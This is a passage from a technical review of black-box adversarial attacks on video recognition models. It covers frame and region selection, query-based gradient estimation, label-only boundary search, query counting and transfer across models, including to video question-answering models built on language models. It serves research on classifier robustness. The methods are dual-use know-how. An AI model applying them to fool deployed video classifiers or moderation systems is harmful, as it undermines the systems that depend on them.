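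where $y$ is the score of the predicted class and $s_k^{ij}$ is the value at position $(i,j)$ in the features that the frame network extracts from frame $k$. The weight measures how strongly the score responds to those features. In C3D, each set of features covers several frames, so a frame's weight is the average over all the sets that include it. The attack adds frames in descending order of weight until they account for 30% of the total, or 40% in a targeted attack.

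Xu and colleagues compared this ranking with choosing frames at fixed positions and with choosing the frames that differ most from their neighbours. They used one correctly classified video per class. All three methods eventually fooled the model on every video, so the table shows the average number of steps an untargeted attack needed.

| Victim model and dataset | Fixed positions | Largest frame differences | Gradient ranking |
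|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 144 | 163 | 114 |
| Recurrent, UCF101 | 51 | 57 | 35 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 177 | 181 | 132 |
| Recurrent, HMDB51 | 44 | 49 | 28 |

Gradient ranking needed 21% to 37% fewer steps than fixed positions. It also altered fewer frames, about three of 16 instead of four, and produced a smaller average perturbation. Part of the advantage may come from the objective, which Xu and colleagues also changed. Their attack starts reducing the size of the perturbation only once the label is wrong, while the original method with fixed positions balances a wrong label against a small perturbation throughout.

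Choosing the frames with the largest differences was slower than using fixed positions in every test, including the targeted ones. The frames that change most visibly are apparently not the ones that most affect the classifier's output.

Gradient ranking helped less in targeted attacks. On C3D and UCF101, it reduced the average number of steps only from 347 to 329. Xu and colleagues suggest that each frame's importance changes as the perturbation grows, so a ranking from the clean video becomes outdated during a long attack.

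### Searching by trial: DeepSAVA

DeepSAVA, the 2021 attack by Mu and colleagues, judges frames by attacking them. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the minimum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. The search alternates with the gradient steps that build the perturbation:

1. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the loss for masks that the attack has not tried. The search picks the mask with the largest expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(\mathcal{L}^{+}-\mathcal{L}(M),\,0)]$, where $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the lowest loss so far. This favours masks that look promising or whose result is very uncertain.
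2. The attack adjusts the pixel displacements and noise in the chosen frames by gradient descent, and records the resulting loss.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the mask with the lowest loss and produces the final video.

The table compares the search with always altering the first frame. In both versions, the attack could alter one frame out of 40.

| Victim model | UCF101: first frame | UCF101: searched frame | HMDB51: first frame | HMDB51: searched frame |
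|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 47.6% | 99.9% | 46.4% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3, frame by frame | 68.9% | 70.4% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Frame network plus recurrent network | 56.2% | 57.2% | 99.3% | 100% |

The search doubled the success rate on I3D but made little difference on the other two models. Mu and colleagues found that it mostly picked early frames for the recurrent model, so the first frame was already a good choice. The best position varied for the other models.

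The gain on I3D persisted when the size of the changes was limited. The search raised the success rate from 48.1% to 88.6% with the $l_{2,1}$ norm capped at 0.08, and from 16.6% to 35.4% with SSIM kept at 0.98 or higher. On the recurrent model, under similar caps, the search never changed the rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Mu and colleagues also compared the search with brute force, which attacks each of the 40 frames in turn, on 100 UCF101 videos. On each model, the two methods had the same success rate: 100% on I3D, 72.2% on Inception-v3 and 55.8% on the recurrent model. The search took 16 seconds per video, while brute force took 70. Two other search methods, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, were slower than brute force, at about 200 seconds.

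The brute-force result also explains why the search helped so little on the recurrent model. Even the best single frame fooled it on only 55.8% of these videos, so exceeding that rate would have required altering more frames or making a stronger change.

### Would random frames do as well?

DeepSAVA's results show that the choice of frame matters on I3D, but they don't show that Bayesian optimisation is needed to find a good one. The first frame is a weak baseline for testing this because it lies at the edge of the clip, where a 3D convolutional network has fewer neighbouring frames through which to spread a disturbance. The baseline also allows only one attempt, while the search allows several. Brute force took 1.76 seconds per frame, so 16 seconds is enough for about nine attempts.

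A fairer test would attack nine random frames and keep the best result. If every frame independently had the same 47.6% chance of success as the first frame, at least one of the nine attempts would succeed on 99.7% of videos, almost exactly the rate that the search achieved. Real frames are not independent, because a video that resists an attack on one frame will often resist it on others. But even if only ten of the 40 frames were vulnerable, in line with the one-in-four pattern that Hwang and colleagues found, nine different random frames would include at least one of those ten 95% of the time.

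These are estimates. Mu et al. must have obtained a result for every frame in the brute-force test, and averaging those results would give the success rate of a single random frame, but they report only the best frame for each video. Wei et al. and Xu et al. also do not compare their methods with random frames.

The closest evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues, who tested each frame position separately. On ir-CSN, attacking even the least vulnerable frame had a high success rate under their loosest limit, so a random frame would also do well and selection can add little. Selection can help more on I3D and SlowFast, where vulnerability varied much more between positions.

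Searching over several frames would be a harder test of Bayesian optimisation, because the number of possible subsets grows quickly. Mu and colleagues report one such comparison, with four frames on the recurrent model, and the success rate rose only from 93.0% to 93.5%.

### Learning the choice from feedback

SVA, the reinforcement learning attack that Yan and colleagues first published in 2020, trains an agent to choose the frames during the attack. An image network summarises each frame, and a recurrent network reads the summaries forwards and backwards and gives each frame a probability of selection. The attack draws a set of frames at random according to these probabilities, perturbs them and calculates a reward:

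$$R=R_{div}+2R_{rep}+3R_{attack}$$

$R_{div}$ is high when the chosen frames differ from one another, and $R_{rep}$ is high when every frame in the clip resembles at least one chosen frame. Both depend only on the video. $R_{attack}$ depends on the victim model:

$$R_{attack}=\begin{cases} e^{-P/0.05} & \text{up to 15,000 queries}\\ 0.999\,e^{-P/0.05} & \text{between 15,000 and 30,000 queries}\\ -1 & \text{above 30,000 queries}\end{cases}$$

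Here $P$ is the MAP on a scale from 0 to 1. After five draws on the same video, the agent raises the probabilities of choices that led to above-average rewards, and the process repeats.

The agent's reward is much higher for small perturbations but falls very little as the number of queries grows. Increasing the queries from 15,000 to almost 30,000 lowers $R_{attack}$ by only 0.1%. This may help explain why SVA used nearly 25,000 queries on average in one of its tests.

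Yan and colleagues also tested a variant, SVAL, that replaces $R_{attack}$ with a reward for choosing a set number of frames. They trained its agent on half of the videos without feedback from the victim model, although they used attack results to set the number of frames. The table compares their results for the two methods on untargeted attacks to show what the feedback adds.

| Victim model and dataset | Queries: SVAL | Queries: SVA | Success: SVAL | Success: SVA | MAP: SVAL | MAP: SVA |
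|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 8,368 | 9,402 | 83% | 86% | 3.18 | 2.45 |
| Recurrent, UCF101 | 4,132 | 6,132 | 68% | 63% | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 10,728 | 24,949 | 94% | 98% | 2.45 | 2.39 |
| Recurrent, HMDB51 | 10,892 | 18,868 | 68% | 64% | 1.95 | 3.16 |

Feedback raised the number of queries in every test, more than doubling it in one. The success rate rose by a few points on C3D and fell by a few on the recurrent model. The tests used 100 UCF101 videos and 50 HMDB51 videos, so differences this small could be due to chance. The perturbation became clearly smaller in one test and larger in another.

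In targeted attacks, feedback seems to help more. It cut the MAP by about 45% in all four tests, with similar success rates. But this MAP averages over the whole video, and SVA altered far fewer frames than SVAL. On C3D and UCF101, dividing the MAP by the share of frames altered gives an average change of 8.5 per altered frame for both versions, so SVA's lower MAP there came from altering fewer frames.

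An ablation on 20 videos shows the same pattern. Without the agent, the attack altered every frame and had a MAP of 6.5. With the full agent, it altered a quarter of the frames and had a MAP of 1.9, or about 7.3 per altered frame. Altering a quarter of the frames was therefore enough, at roughly the same strength per frame. Yan and colleagues did not test a random quarter, so it is unclear how much the agent's choice of frames contributed.

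*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Wang, Sha and Yang, 2021) presents a method that later work calls RLSB. Its agent learns a general policy before the attack instead of starting again with every video. Like the Heuristic attack, RLSB begins with the difference between the original video and a video of another class. The agent sees this difference and picks a frame to restore. It earns 1 point if the label stays wrong and 0 if the correct label returns, which ends the round. It loses 1 point if it picks a frame it has already restored.

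For an untargeted attack, the trained agent works on new videos without further training. For a targeted attack, the researchers fine-tune it on the video being attacked, and the reward for a successful restoration becomes the model's probability for the chosen class. The agent therefore learns to restore the frames that matter least to that class.

### Choosing frames without queries

Haghjooei and Rezghi, in *QEBB*, published in 2024, select frames without consulting the victim model at all. They use k-means clustering, which sorts the frames into groups by similarity. The algorithm assigns each frame to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. From each group $C_j$ with centre $\mu_j$, the attack takes the most typical frame:

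$$\chi_j=\arg\min_{x\in C_j}\|x-\mu_j\|^2$$

With five groups, this gives five of the 16 frames. A second version takes the 20% of each group closest to the centre.

QEBB fooled C3D on every video with about 350 queries per attack. In the same comparison, the Heuristic attack needed 5,948 queries on HMDB51 and 53,596 on UCF101, with perturbations of about the same size. Most of this difference must come from parts of the attack other than selection, perhaps from when each attack stops, although Haghjooei and Rezghi credit their selection method. Wei and colleagues report that selection took only about 12% of the Heuristic attack's queries in untargeted tests, and removing that share from the HMDB51 figure would still leave more than 5,200.

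The test also does not show that typical frames are better targets. K-means uses only the pixels, and Xu and colleagues found that another pixel-only criterion, the difference between frames, did worse than fixed positions. Clusters of similar frames also tend to follow one another in time, so QEBB's five frames are probably spread across the clip. Five evenly spaced frames might work equally well and would make a simple baseline.

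### Choosing regions as well as frames

Several of these attacks also restrict the change to part of each frame. The Heuristic attack and RLSB use saliency maps, which mark the areas that stand out in a picture. RLSB finds these areas by measuring how much each spot differs from its surroundings. Software computes the maps from the video without querying the classifier.

When Wei and colleagues reduced the altered region from the whole frame to 20% of it, the median number of queries fell from 16,085 to 8,770. But the average change inside the region more than doubled, and the success rate fell from 100% to 90%. They chose to alter 60% of the frame for untargeted attacks and 80% for targeted ones.

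Saliency is a less reliable guide in targeted attacks. The areas that stand out in a video of someone applying make-up may have little to do with the class "archery". In one of Wei and colleagues' targeted tests, on the recurrent model and HMDB51, selecting regions as well as frames raised the MAP from 4.1 to 12.8. RLSB addresses this mismatch by combining the salient areas of the original with those of a video from the chosen class.

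Newer methods learn the frames and regions together. Ramesh Babu and colleagues describe AstFocus, from 2023, as a pair of agents that share a reward, one choosing frames and the other choosing patches within them. Their own 2025 method also has two agents:

- The frame agent decides for each frame whether to alter it, taking account of the whole video and the frames it has already seen. Its rewards favour a small, representative selection.
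- The region agent first picks a large square of the frame and then a smaller patch inside it. It earns more for squares that contain an object and for patches with a lot of motion.

Both agents also receive a reward when the victim model's confidence in its original label falls. In each round, the agents choose patches, the attack distorts those patches, and the agents learn from the model's response.

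An ablation compared each agent on its own with the pair:

| Agents | MAP | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Frame agent only | 1.021 | 149 |
| Region agent only | 0.975 | 136 |
| Both | 0.81 | 110 |

The two agents together used 19% fewer queries than the region agent alone. Their MAP was 17% better than the region agent's and 21% better than the frame agent's. Ramesh Babu and colleagues give 21% as the improvement over the best single agent, but the region agent was the better of the two. The ablation again lacks a version with random frames or patches, so it shows that the agents complement each other but not how much either has learned.

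### Does selection save queries?

Selecting frames makes a black-box attack's search smaller. If the attack alters only two of a C3D clip's 16 frames, it searches over 75,264 colour values instead of 602,112, so estimating a useful direction should take fewer queries. Haghjooei and Rezghi relied on key frames in QEBB, but in *TenAd* (2025) they object that finding those frames takes queries too. They add that the Heuristic attack and SVA ignore interactions between frames. This is fair for the Heuristic attack's initial ranking, but both attacks later test frames in combination.

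Wei and colleagues' results support both sides. The table shows the median number of queries in seven of their eight tests for an attack on all frames, one on selected frames, and one on salient regions of selected frames.

| Test | All frames | Selected frames | Selected frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, C3D, UCF101 | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| Untargeted, recurrent, UCF101 | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 |
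| Untargeted, C3D, HMDB51 | 14,510 | 13,537 | 10,616 |
| Untargeted, recurrent, HMDB51 | 18,655 | 15,370 | 13,312 |
| Targeted, C3D, UCF101 | 207,945 | 313,229 | 167,217 |
| Targeted, recurrent, UCF101 | 445,279 | 566,719 | 399,655 |
| Targeted, recurrent, HMDB51 | 224,414 | 339,367 | 206,120 |

Selecting frames reduced the number of queries by 7% to 18% in three of the four untargeted tests, but increased it by 19% in the fourth and by 27% to 51% in the targeted tests. Wei and colleagues explain that the search for key frames used 39.75% of all queries in targeted attacks. If that share holds for each test, the attack itself needed 9% to 23% fewer queries on the selected frames than on all frames, but the search used more queries than this saved.

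Adding regions reduced the total below that of the all-frames attack in every row. However, Wei and colleagues did not test regions without frame selection, which might have lowered the total further.

Wang and colleagues got less favourable results when they ran the Heuristic attack themselves in 2021. It needed more queries than its all-frames counterpart in seven of eight tests, even when it also selected regions within frames. They report means instead of medians, so a few very long attacks may have raised their figures.

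Wang and colleagues compared their attack, RLSB, with Sign-OPT, the same underlying attack applied to every pixel. In untargeted tests, RLSB used 38% to 69% fewer queries, even though about 40% of its queries went on selection. These figures leave out the average of 17,600 queries needed to train RLSB's agent. Wang and colleagues write that at most ten attacks make up for this, but by their figures it takes two attacks on C3D with UCF101 and eleven on either model with HMDB51. An attacker interested in a single video would need fewer queries without the agent. Sign-OPT also selects neither frames nor regions, so the saving may come mostly from selecting regions.

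The query counts reported by Ramesh Babu and colleagues have the same limitation. They are averages over test videos, so they leave out the queries used to train the agents on other videos.

Haghjooei and Rezghi's *TenAd* instead alters every frame, using a perturbation with a simple structure that takes only 243 numbers to describe. They report about 22 queries per attack on C3D, compared with thousands for the Heuristic attack and SVA. This strongly supports reducing the number of values to search, but it does not rule out selecting frames as well. An attacker could combine such a structure with fixed positions or clustering, since neither needs any queries.

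## What must the attacker know about the model, and how many queries does the attack need?

An attacker who has the victim model's weights can compute exact gradients and needs no queries. An attacker without the weights must either query the model and learn from its outputs or attack without feedback. The number of queries an attack needs depends on how much information each output contains and how many values the attack has to search.

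### Four levels of access

- With the weights and gradients, one pass forwards and one backwards through the network show how every value in the clip affects the loss.
- With class scores, the attacker can make a small change, see how the model's confidence responds, and estimate the gradient from many such tests.
- With the top label only, most small changes have no visible effect because the label changes only at the boundary between two classes. The attacker has to search for that boundary.
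- With no contact, the attacker gets no feedback and cannot check whether the attack works. FeatureFool, by Tang and colleagues, works at this level.

Gupta and colleagues note that attacks that use scores are also called "partial-information" attacks, and those that use only the label are called "hard-label" or "decision-based". They consider label-only access more realistic than score access because deployed systems often don't return full scores.

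Attacks that use scores also differ in how many scores the attacker must see. V-BAD, the 2019 attack by Jiang and colleagues, uses only the top label and its probability, so in a targeted attack the attacker sees the chosen class's probability only when that class is on top. V-BAD therefore starts with a video of the chosen class and gradually moves it towards the original video while keeping the chosen class on top. An attacker who sees every score can start from the original video.

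An attacker who never queries the model may still know a lot about it. Gupta and colleagues object that many attacks built on surrogate models assume access to the victim model's training data and list of classes. Other attackers train the surrogate on the victim model's outputs. This takes many queries at first, but later attacks need none.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The simplest method changes one value at a time. If $L$ is the attacker's loss, computed from the scores, and $e_i$ is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, then

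$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+\epsilon e_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}$$

for a small step $\epsilon$. This is a finite difference. Each value needs its own query, plus one query for the unaltered clip. A C3D clip has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values, so a single gradient would take 602,113 queries, and an attack usually needs many gradients.

Practical attacks change all the values at once, in random directions, and average the results. *A Robust Adversarial Example Attack Based on Video Augmentation* (2023) uses an estimate of this kind:

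$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{L(x+\mu\phi_n)-L(x)}{\mu}\,\phi_n$$

Each $\phi_n$ is a list of random numbers, one for every value in the clip, and $\mu$ is a small step. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises in that direction, and the formula uses it as the direction's weight. This takes $N+1$ queries however many values the clip has, but the estimate is poor unless $N$ is large. For a clip with $D$ values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, is roughly

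$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{D+N}}$$

For the C3D clip, one random direction gives a similarity of about 0.001, and reaching 0.1 takes about 6,000 directions. With only 243 values to search, three directions are enough to reach 0.1. The number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of values.

But attacks can succeed with very inaccurate estimates. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of their attack that searches over every pixel value, and its estimates had a similarity of only 0.003. This version still fooled I3D on 98% of UCF101 videos, using 11,571 queries on average. Each step reduces the loss a little, and these reductions add up over many steps.

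Searching fewer directions saves queries only if those directions affect the model more than random ones do. If an attack searches a random subset of directions, its gradient estimate within that subset becomes more accurate, but the subset contains only a small part of the gradient, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The following three attacks look for more influential directions in image models, in the video's motion and in simple geometric changes.

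### Starting from image models

V-BAD begins with a rough perturbation from image classifiers and uses queries to correct it:

1. Three public image networks produce a perturbation for each frame. In an untargeted attack, it pushes the frame's internal features towards those of random noise. In a targeted attack, it pushes them towards the features of a video from the chosen class.
2. The attack divides each frame into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. By querying the victim, it estimates a weight for each patch that strengthens, weakens or reverses the perturbation there.
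3. It takes one step with the weighted perturbation and repeats the process.

A 32-frame clip has 2,048 of these weights, compared with 4.8 million colour values if its frames are 224 by 224 pixels. In a test on 20 UCF101 classes, V-BAD needed 49,797 queries when it started from the image networks' perturbations and 107,499 when it started from random ones.

The image networks' perturbations were almost perpendicular to the video model's true gradient and even pointed very slightly the wrong way. They seem to provide useful patterns within each patch, and the attack uses queries to work out how to combine them. After the queries corrected the direction, its similarity to the true gradient was 0.0047, about 50% higher than in the version that searches over every value.

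### Using the video's motion

*Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the movement in the video to shape the random directions. The attack uses estimates of the motion between frames to give pixels in each frame that move the same way the same noise value, so the noise forms blocks that follow the motion.

The attack also keeps a running estimate $g$ of the gradient instead of starting again at each step. If $r$ is the motion-shaped noise, it compares two slightly different versions of $g$:

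$$\Delta = \frac{L(x+\epsilon(g-\delta r))-L(x+\epsilon(g+\delta r))}{\delta\epsilon}\,r \qquad\quad g \leftarrow g-\eta\Delta$$

The constants $\delta$, $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ set the step sizes. If adding the noise to $g$ raises the loss more than subtracting it does, the update moves $g$ towards the noise. The attack then changes the video in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round takes three queries: two for the comparison and one to check whether the label has changed.

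An ablation with I3D on 30 UCF101 classes tested whether the motion matters:

| Noise used for the search | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise for every frame | 15,798 | 90.0% |
| The same noise in every frame | 22,908 | 93.3% |
| Noise arranged by random values in the moving areas | 13,773 | 93.3% |
| Noise arranged by the actual motion | 6,876 | 100% |

Using the same noise in every frame leaves far fewer values to search, but it increased the number of queries needed. An attack that used the video's actual motion needed only half as many queries as one that used random values in the same areas, so knowing where things move was not enough to match it.

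The choice of loss mattered almost as much. Zhang and colleagues used the gap between the two highest logits, the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. With a loss based on probabilities, the attack needed 13,217 queries in the same setting and succeeded on 90% of videos. An attacker who sees only probabilities can still compute the logit gap, because it equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. But the attacker needs the logits or probabilities of at least two classes, which is more than V-BAD requires.

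### Searching over geometric changes

The motion in the original video may not be the best guide to how a perturbation should change over time. GEO-TRAP, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021), therefore searches for how the perturbation should change. It draws one frame of random noise and, for each video frame, a few numbers that shift and resize the noise. It then updates the gradient estimate in the same way as the motion-excited sampler.

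For a C3D clip, each random direction consists of 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 noise values and 16 × 3 = 48 geometric values. The total of 37,680 is about one-sixteenth of the 602,112 values in the full clip. Most of the reduction comes from using one noise frame for the whole clip. On Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, versions that also rotated or skewed the noise tended to need more queries.

GEO-TRAP used 13% to 73% fewer queries than the motion-excited sampler in eight untargeted tests, with four victim models and two datasets. Its success rate was the same or higher in every test.

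But when Ramesh Babu and colleagues compared these attacks in 2025, V-BAD needed fewer queries than both of its successors, GEO-TRAP and the motion-excited sampler, in all six tests on the models TSM, TSN and C3D. On C3D with UCF101, for example, V-BAD used 4,890 queries, GEO-TRAP 7,045 and the motion-excited sampler 8,132. V-BAD and GEO-TRAP each succeeded on 75% of the videos, and the motion-excited sampler on 62%.

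### Finding the boundary from labels

A label cannot show that the model has become slightly less confident, but it can show how far a video is from a class boundary. For a direction $\theta$, let

$$g(\theta)=\min\Big\{\lambda>0 : F\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)\neq y\Big\}$$

where $F$ is the model's label and $y$ is the correct one. This is the shortest distance in that direction at which the label becomes wrong. The attacker finds a wrong label somewhere along the direction and then repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes. Ten halvings reduce the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

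The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest distance. Since small changes in direction usually change the distance gradually, finite differences work here too:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

Here $u$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is a small step. The Heuristic attack by Wei and colleagues averages 20 such estimates before each update. If measuring each distance takes ten queries, one update takes about 200 queries, while the motion-excited sampler uses three.

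The Heuristic attack needs the label's probability only to rank frames. Its boundary search starts from a video the model already misclassifies, so further queries only make the perturbation smaller. This explains how the attack could reach a 100% success rate in all its main tests, and why its query count is hard to interpret without the final size of the perturbation.

### A search over 243 values

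TenAd, from 2025, uses the same kind of boundary search with only the top label, but it limits the perturbation to a simple pattern. *TenAd* treats the perturbation as the product of four short lists of numbers:

$$E_{whct}=\lambda\,a_w\,b_h\,c_c\,d_t$$

The lists $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ contain one number for each column, row, colour and frame, respectively. The attack scales each list to unit length, and $\lambda$ is then the distance to the boundary. A perturbation of this form is called rank-one. For a C3D clip, it has 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 free values, about one for every 2,500 values in the full clip. The pattern has the same shape in every frame, and only its strength and sign can vary over time.

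V-BAD estimates only patch weights, and with an 8 by 8 grid a 16-frame clip has 1,024 of them. The TenAd paper's comparison instead gives V-BAD a search space of 602,112 values. Counting only patch weights, TenAd's search space is smaller than V-BAD's by a factor of about four, rather than 2,500.

TenAd fooled C3D on 98.1% of UCF101 videos and 99.2% of HMDB51 videos with about 22 queries per attack. If measuring each distance takes ten queries, 22 queries are enough for two measurements, while one update requires two or five, depending on the version. The optimisation therefore probably contributed little, and most of the success may come from the starting pattern. A test with random rank-one patterns would show how much the search adds.

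TenAd's altered videos may also be more distorted than the paper suggests. TenAd changed each value by 4.3 to 4.6 steps on average, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 for V-BAD in the same tests. The paper still concludes that TenAd's videos look more like the originals, based on an SSIM of about 0.4 for TenAd and less than 0.0001 for V-BAD. An SSIM near zero would mean that V-BAD's videos hardly resemble the originals, which is implausible for such small changes. The column may show dissimilarity instead, in which case TenAd's videos are more distorted.

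### Combining labels with a surrogate

Label-only attacks can also use a surrogate to generate perturbations. Gupta and colleagues did this in 2022, limiting any change to 4 steps. Each perturbation pushed the surrogate's internal features in a new direction, and they used the victim's label only to check whether it had worked. Against an R(2+1)D network trained on Kinetics-400, the success rate rose from 17% with one query to 29% with ten, but only to 35% with 1,000. Random perturbations reached 5% with 1,000 queries.

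The attack was less effective against transformers. With 100 queries, it fooled two versions of the video transformer MViT on 9% and 14% of videos, compared with 27% to 35% for four convolutional networks.

Research on images is moving in a similar direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) presents a faster boundary search and a version that uses several surrogate models to improve the gradient estimate.

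### Reported query numbers

The table shows each attack's results on UCF101 from the paper that introduced it, with success rates in brackets.

| Attack | Victim model | Untargeted queries | Targeted queries | Query cap | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | I3D | 3,642 (100%) | 60,687 (98.0%) | 300,000 | mean, successes only |
| Motion-excited sampler | I3D | 4,748 (98.0%) | other datasets only | 60,000 untargeted, 200,000 targeted | mean, failures counted at the cap |
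| GEO-TRAP | I3D | 4,887 (97.4%) | 76,708 (74.6%) | 60,000 untargeted, 200,000 targeted | mean, failures included |
| GEO-TRAP | C3D | 11,490 (86.2%) | 71,820 (85.8%) | 60,000 untargeted, 200,000 targeted | mean, failures included |
| Heuristic | C3D | 12,940 (100%) | 167,217 (100%) | none stated | median |
| TenAd | C3D | 22 (98.1%) | not tested | none stated | mean |

The attacks also differ in how much they may change the video. In untargeted attacks, the limit was about 13 steps for V-BAD, 8 for the motion-excited sampler and 10 for GEO-TRAP. The Heuristic attack and TenAd have no fixed limit and minimize the perturbation instead.

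### How to count queries

The treatment of failed videos can change which attack looks better. If an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of videos with an average of $Q_s$ queries, and every failure uses the full cap $Q_{max}$, the average over all videos is

$$\bar{Q}=s\,Q_s+(1-s)\,Q_{max}$$

Jiang and colleagues compared fixed and random starting perturbations. In successful attacks, the fixed ones needed an average of 51,786 queries and the random ones 107,499. But the fixed ones failed on 30% of videos, compared with 5% for the random ones. If each failure counts as 300,000 queries, the averages rise to about 126,000 for the fixed perturbations and 117,000 for the random ones, so the random ones need fewer queries.

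Failed attacks can greatly raise the average query count even when most attacks succeed. GEO-TRAP's average of 11,490 queries on C3D includes the 13.8% of videos on which it failed. If those attacks all reached the cap of 60,000 queries, the successful ones averaged about 3,700.

Including failures in the average does not solve the problem if an attack can stop early. Li, Aich and colleagues report 26,741 queries for the Heuristic attack in a targeted test on C3D, where it succeeded on only 29% of videos. If all the failures had used the full 200,000 queries, the average would have been at least 142,000. A graph of success rate against queries avoids this problem because it shows how many videos the attack has fooled after any given number of queries.

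The total should also include the queries used to select frames and a share of those used to train any selection policy:

$$Q_{total}=\frac{Q_{training}}{V}+Q_{selection}+Q_{attack}$$

Here $V$ is the number of videos attacked. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report that their trained agents need as few as 306 queries per video on UCF101, but they used 70% of the dataset, about 9,300 videos, for training. If training took as many queries per video as testing, one pass through those videos would take nearly three million queries.

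Researchers need to report targeted and untargeted attacks separately because targeted attacks need far more queries. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with V-BAD, targeted attacks needed 17 to 242 times as many queries as untargeted ones, depending on the model and dataset. They say that an untargeted attack takes only about 10% of the queries of a targeted one, which understates the gap in their results.

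The abbreviation "MQ" can mislead readers because Wei and colleagues use it for the median number of queries, while *TenAd* uses it for the mean. Papers also differ on whether to count the final submission as a query. Gupta and colleagues count an attack built entirely on a surrogate as one query, because the attacker still has to submit the altered video, whereas Tang and colleagues call theirs a zero-query attack.

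VCR-Bench limits black-box attacks to 200 iterations, but the number of queries per iteration varies widely between attacks. Over 200 iterations, the motion-excited sampler would use 600 queries, while V-BAD, which uses 48 queries for each gradient estimate, would need at least 9,600. Plinskiy and colleagues treat query counts as secondary to success rates, but recommend using them to check whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack stopped too soon.

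## Does an attack made for one model or video work on others?

An attacker who can't query the victim model has to build the attack elsewhere and hope that it carries over. Researchers call this transferability, but they use the word for several different tests:

- In transfer across models, the attacker builds a perturbation for one video on a surrogate model and tries it on a victim that learned the same classes.
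- In transfer across datasets, the victim learned from other videos and often has other classes, so the surrogate's class scores no longer correspond to the victim's.
- In transfer from images to video, the surrogate is an image network that looks at one frame at a time.
- In transfer across videos, the model stays the same and the video changes. A perturbation that works on many videos is universal.

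Some experiments combine these tests. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, changed both the model and the dataset in 2022.

### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix pairs each model used to build the perturbation (the source) with each model attacked (the victim). The one below gives success rates for the 2018 Sparse attack by Wei and colleagues, who altered the first 20 of 40 frames in UCF101 videos.

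| Source model | Victim: LSTM | Victim: GRU | Victim: basic recurrent | Victim: average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 97.1% | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| GRU | 92.4% | 100% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| Basic recurrent | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 71.0% |
| Average pooling | 96.8% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 87.3% |

The four numbers on the diagonal are white-box results because the source and the victim are the same model, so only the other twelve measure transfer.

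Fooling rates are safer to compare within a column, where the victim model is the same, than within a row, because some models are easier to fool than others. Perturbations built on the pooling model fooled the LSTM on 96.8% of videos but the pooling model itself on only 87.3%. The rate was higher on the LSTM because that model is easier to fool, since its memory spreads the disturbance to later frames.

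Average success rates can make transfer look much better than it is when they include the source, the model the attack was built on. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attacked four models that answer questions about videos, each of which combines a visual encoder with a language model. They report that a plain gradient attack built on one of these models succeeded on 23% to 29% of questions when averaged over all four, depending on the source. Without the source, the averages fall to between 12% and 17%.

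Some of an attack's apparent success on a second model may not be caused by the attack. When Huang and colleagues built the perturbation on Chat-UniVi and tried it on Video-LLaMA, 21.8% of Video-LLaMA's correct answers became wrong. Yet its overall accuracy fell only from 53.8% to 53.5%, because almost as many wrong answers became right. Most of these changes look like ordinary variation in the model's answers. Asking the same questions about the clean videos a second time would show how much of a success rate comes from this variation.

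### Two matrices for the same attack

In 2021, Mu and colleagues tested the Sparse attack again as a baseline for DeepSAVA, altering seven frames of each video. They describe the rows of their matrix as source models and the columns as victims, but their discussion of the results fits only if the two are swapped.

Three of the paper's claims match its matrix only if the rows are victims. The first is that videos built on the LSTM and GRU models successfully fool the basic recurrent network. The matrix gives 100% for these pairs if rows are victims, but only 34% to 56% if rows are sources. The other two claims are that transfer is worse from recurrent to convolutional models than in the opposite direction, and that I3D is the hardest unseen victim.

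The percentages support the same conclusion. Mu and colleagues define the success rate as a share of the adversarial videos they generated, so all rates for one source should have the same denominator. In the GRU column, DeepSAVA's rates of 85.34%, 31.03% and 8.62% match 99, 36 and 10 videos out of 116. The column for the basic recurrent network also fits 116 videos. But no single number of videos up to 200, the size of their sample, fits all the rates in the I3D row.

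In 2018, the basic recurrent network was harder to fool than the LSTM or GRU models. The 2021 matrix agrees with this only if its rows are sources, which favours the stated reading. The discussion and the percentages seem stronger evidence to me than this resemblance, but the question remains open. The table below shows the Sparse results with the columns of the published matrix read as sources.

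| Source model | Victim: basic recurrent | Victim: LSTM | Victim: GRU | Victim: Inception-v3 | Victim: I3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent | 100% | 34.4% | 40.7% | 22.8% | 7.0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 79.3% | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| GRU | 100% | 64.4% | 100% | 22.9% | 7.6% |
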